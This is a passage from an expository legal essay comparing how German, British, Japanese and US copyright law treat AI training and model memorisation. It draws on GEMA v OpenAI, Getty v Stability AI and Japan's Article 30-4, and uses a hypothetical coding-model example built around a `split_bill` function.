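A Munich court has found copies of song lyrics inside a model's weights. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced lyrics from GEMA's repertoire. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. In passages translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" and held that it did not matter exactly how memorisation works. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics without needing deceptive prompts.

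OpenAI relied on the mining exception. The court said that memorising a text is not part of mining it, because the model then contains the work itself. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, one consideration was that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%.

Commentators disagree about how much of training the ruling forbids. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025) reads it as allowing companies to build a dataset under the exception but not to train a model on it. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the exception as covering training too, unless the training leads to memorisation. The second reading fits the court's reasoning better, since a model that learns only patterns keeps the information and not the text. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization*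 objects that the court undermined the exception by treating a side effect of training as copying. He has a practical point, because developers cannot know in advance which files their model will memorise.

If higher courts agree with the Munich court, a coding model that returns `split_bill` after a simple request contains a copy that the mining exception doesn't excuse, even if the author never opted out. The company would then need permission to keep the model or give it to others. A licence might grant that permission, and its conditions would then matter again.

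Copying would be harder to prove for code than for lyrics. The court could rule out coincidence because two people would not write the same whole song by chance. Much of a source file is standard code, so the owner would again do best to rely on her most unusual lines.

The Swiss law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 and that the case could reach the Court of Justice. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), which covers GEMA's second victory in the same court, against the music generator Suno. The Suno ruling isn't final either.

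### The United Kingdom

British law on programs still largely follows the European directive, including the rights to observe and decompile, but differs on training. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets someone with lawful access copy a work for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A university may train on public repositories under this section, and owners can't prevent this by contract. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain can't rely on the section and needs permission, which open-source licences may give for some files.

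In December 2024 the UK government proposed an exception for commercial training with an opt-out, much like Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive. Musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against it. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the government said it no longer had a preferred option, and it left the 1988 Act unchanged.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in Britain's High Court over the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain, and argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 Judge Joanna Smith rejected that argument because, on the evidence, the model's weights did not store or reproduce the photographs.

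The London and Munich courts differ less than the outcomes of their cases suggest. According to Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, Getty had not given the London court evidence like that in Munich, where simple prompts produced near-identical copies. A programmer who could show that a model returned her file almost word for word would have a better case in London than Getty had, but she would still have to persuade the judge that weights that can produce a text also store it.

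### Japan

Japan's Copyright Act lists what is unprotected more explicitly than American law does. Under Article 10(3), protection for a program doesn't extend to the programming language, the rules for using it or the algorithm, which the Act defines as a way of combining instructions to a computer. Taken literally, that definition covers nearly as much as Duan's "method of operation", but Japanese courts still protect programs whose authors had room for choice and used it in an individual way.

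Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, is the important provision for AI training. It lets anyone use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if the purpose isn't to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work or to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example of such a use. The exception covers commercial use and has no opt-out, but it doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

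This is close to the theory of non-expressive use that Sag defends in the United States. In the Japanese government's explanation, enjoying a program means running it to benefit from its functions. Training on `split_bill` doesn't do that. But companies that turn repositories into practice tasks for a model often do run the code, and they may need the owner's licence to do so.

The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees Japanese copyright law, issued guidance in 2024 that limits the Article 30-4 exception. A developer can't rely on the exception if it trains a model to reproduce the creative expression in the training data, because it then also has a purpose of enjoyment. So a company that fine-tuned a model to imitate one programmer's comments could lose the exception, but a company whose model accidentally memorised a few files during ordinary training probably would not.

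### One developer in four places

Suppose Nadia's company downloads a million public repositories, trains a coding model for sale, and does all the work in one country. One repository contains `split_bill`, with no licence and no notice about AI. The trained model reproduces the function, including its comments, after a simple request.

| Where the company trains | Copying the files | What could change that answer | The model that reproduces `split_bill` |
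|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Infringes unless fair use applies, which is likely but untested for code | Evidence of harm to the author's market | May contain a copy; no ruling yet |
| European Union | Probably lawful under Article 4 | A valid opt-out | Contains a copy, on the Munich court's view, which is under appeal |
| United Kingdom | Infringes | A licence, or a non-commercial purpose | Contains a copy only if the weights store the text |
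| Japan | Probably lawful under Article 30-4 | A purpose of reproducing expression, or unreasonable harm | Probably doesn't undo the exception if accidental |

If the model instead wrote new code that split a bill the same way, its output would probably be lawful in all four places. This is least certain in the United States, where a court that followed the Federal Circuit's 2014 ruling on Java might protect the author's choice of rule for the spare cents. Reproducing the function's text would be riskier in all four. Japan's exception, for instance, doesn't cover output that lets a user enjoy the author's expression.

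Copyright law usually applies country by country, so moving the training from London to Tokyo could change whether Nadia's dataset infringes copyright. Moving helps less for companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, because the EU's AI Act requires them to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs. Under a recital, which explains the Act but isn't binding on its own, this applies wherever the training takes place. If Nadia trained in Tokyo and sold the model in Berlin, an opt-out by `split_bill`'s author could still matter, but the European Commission, not the author, would enforce the policy requirement.
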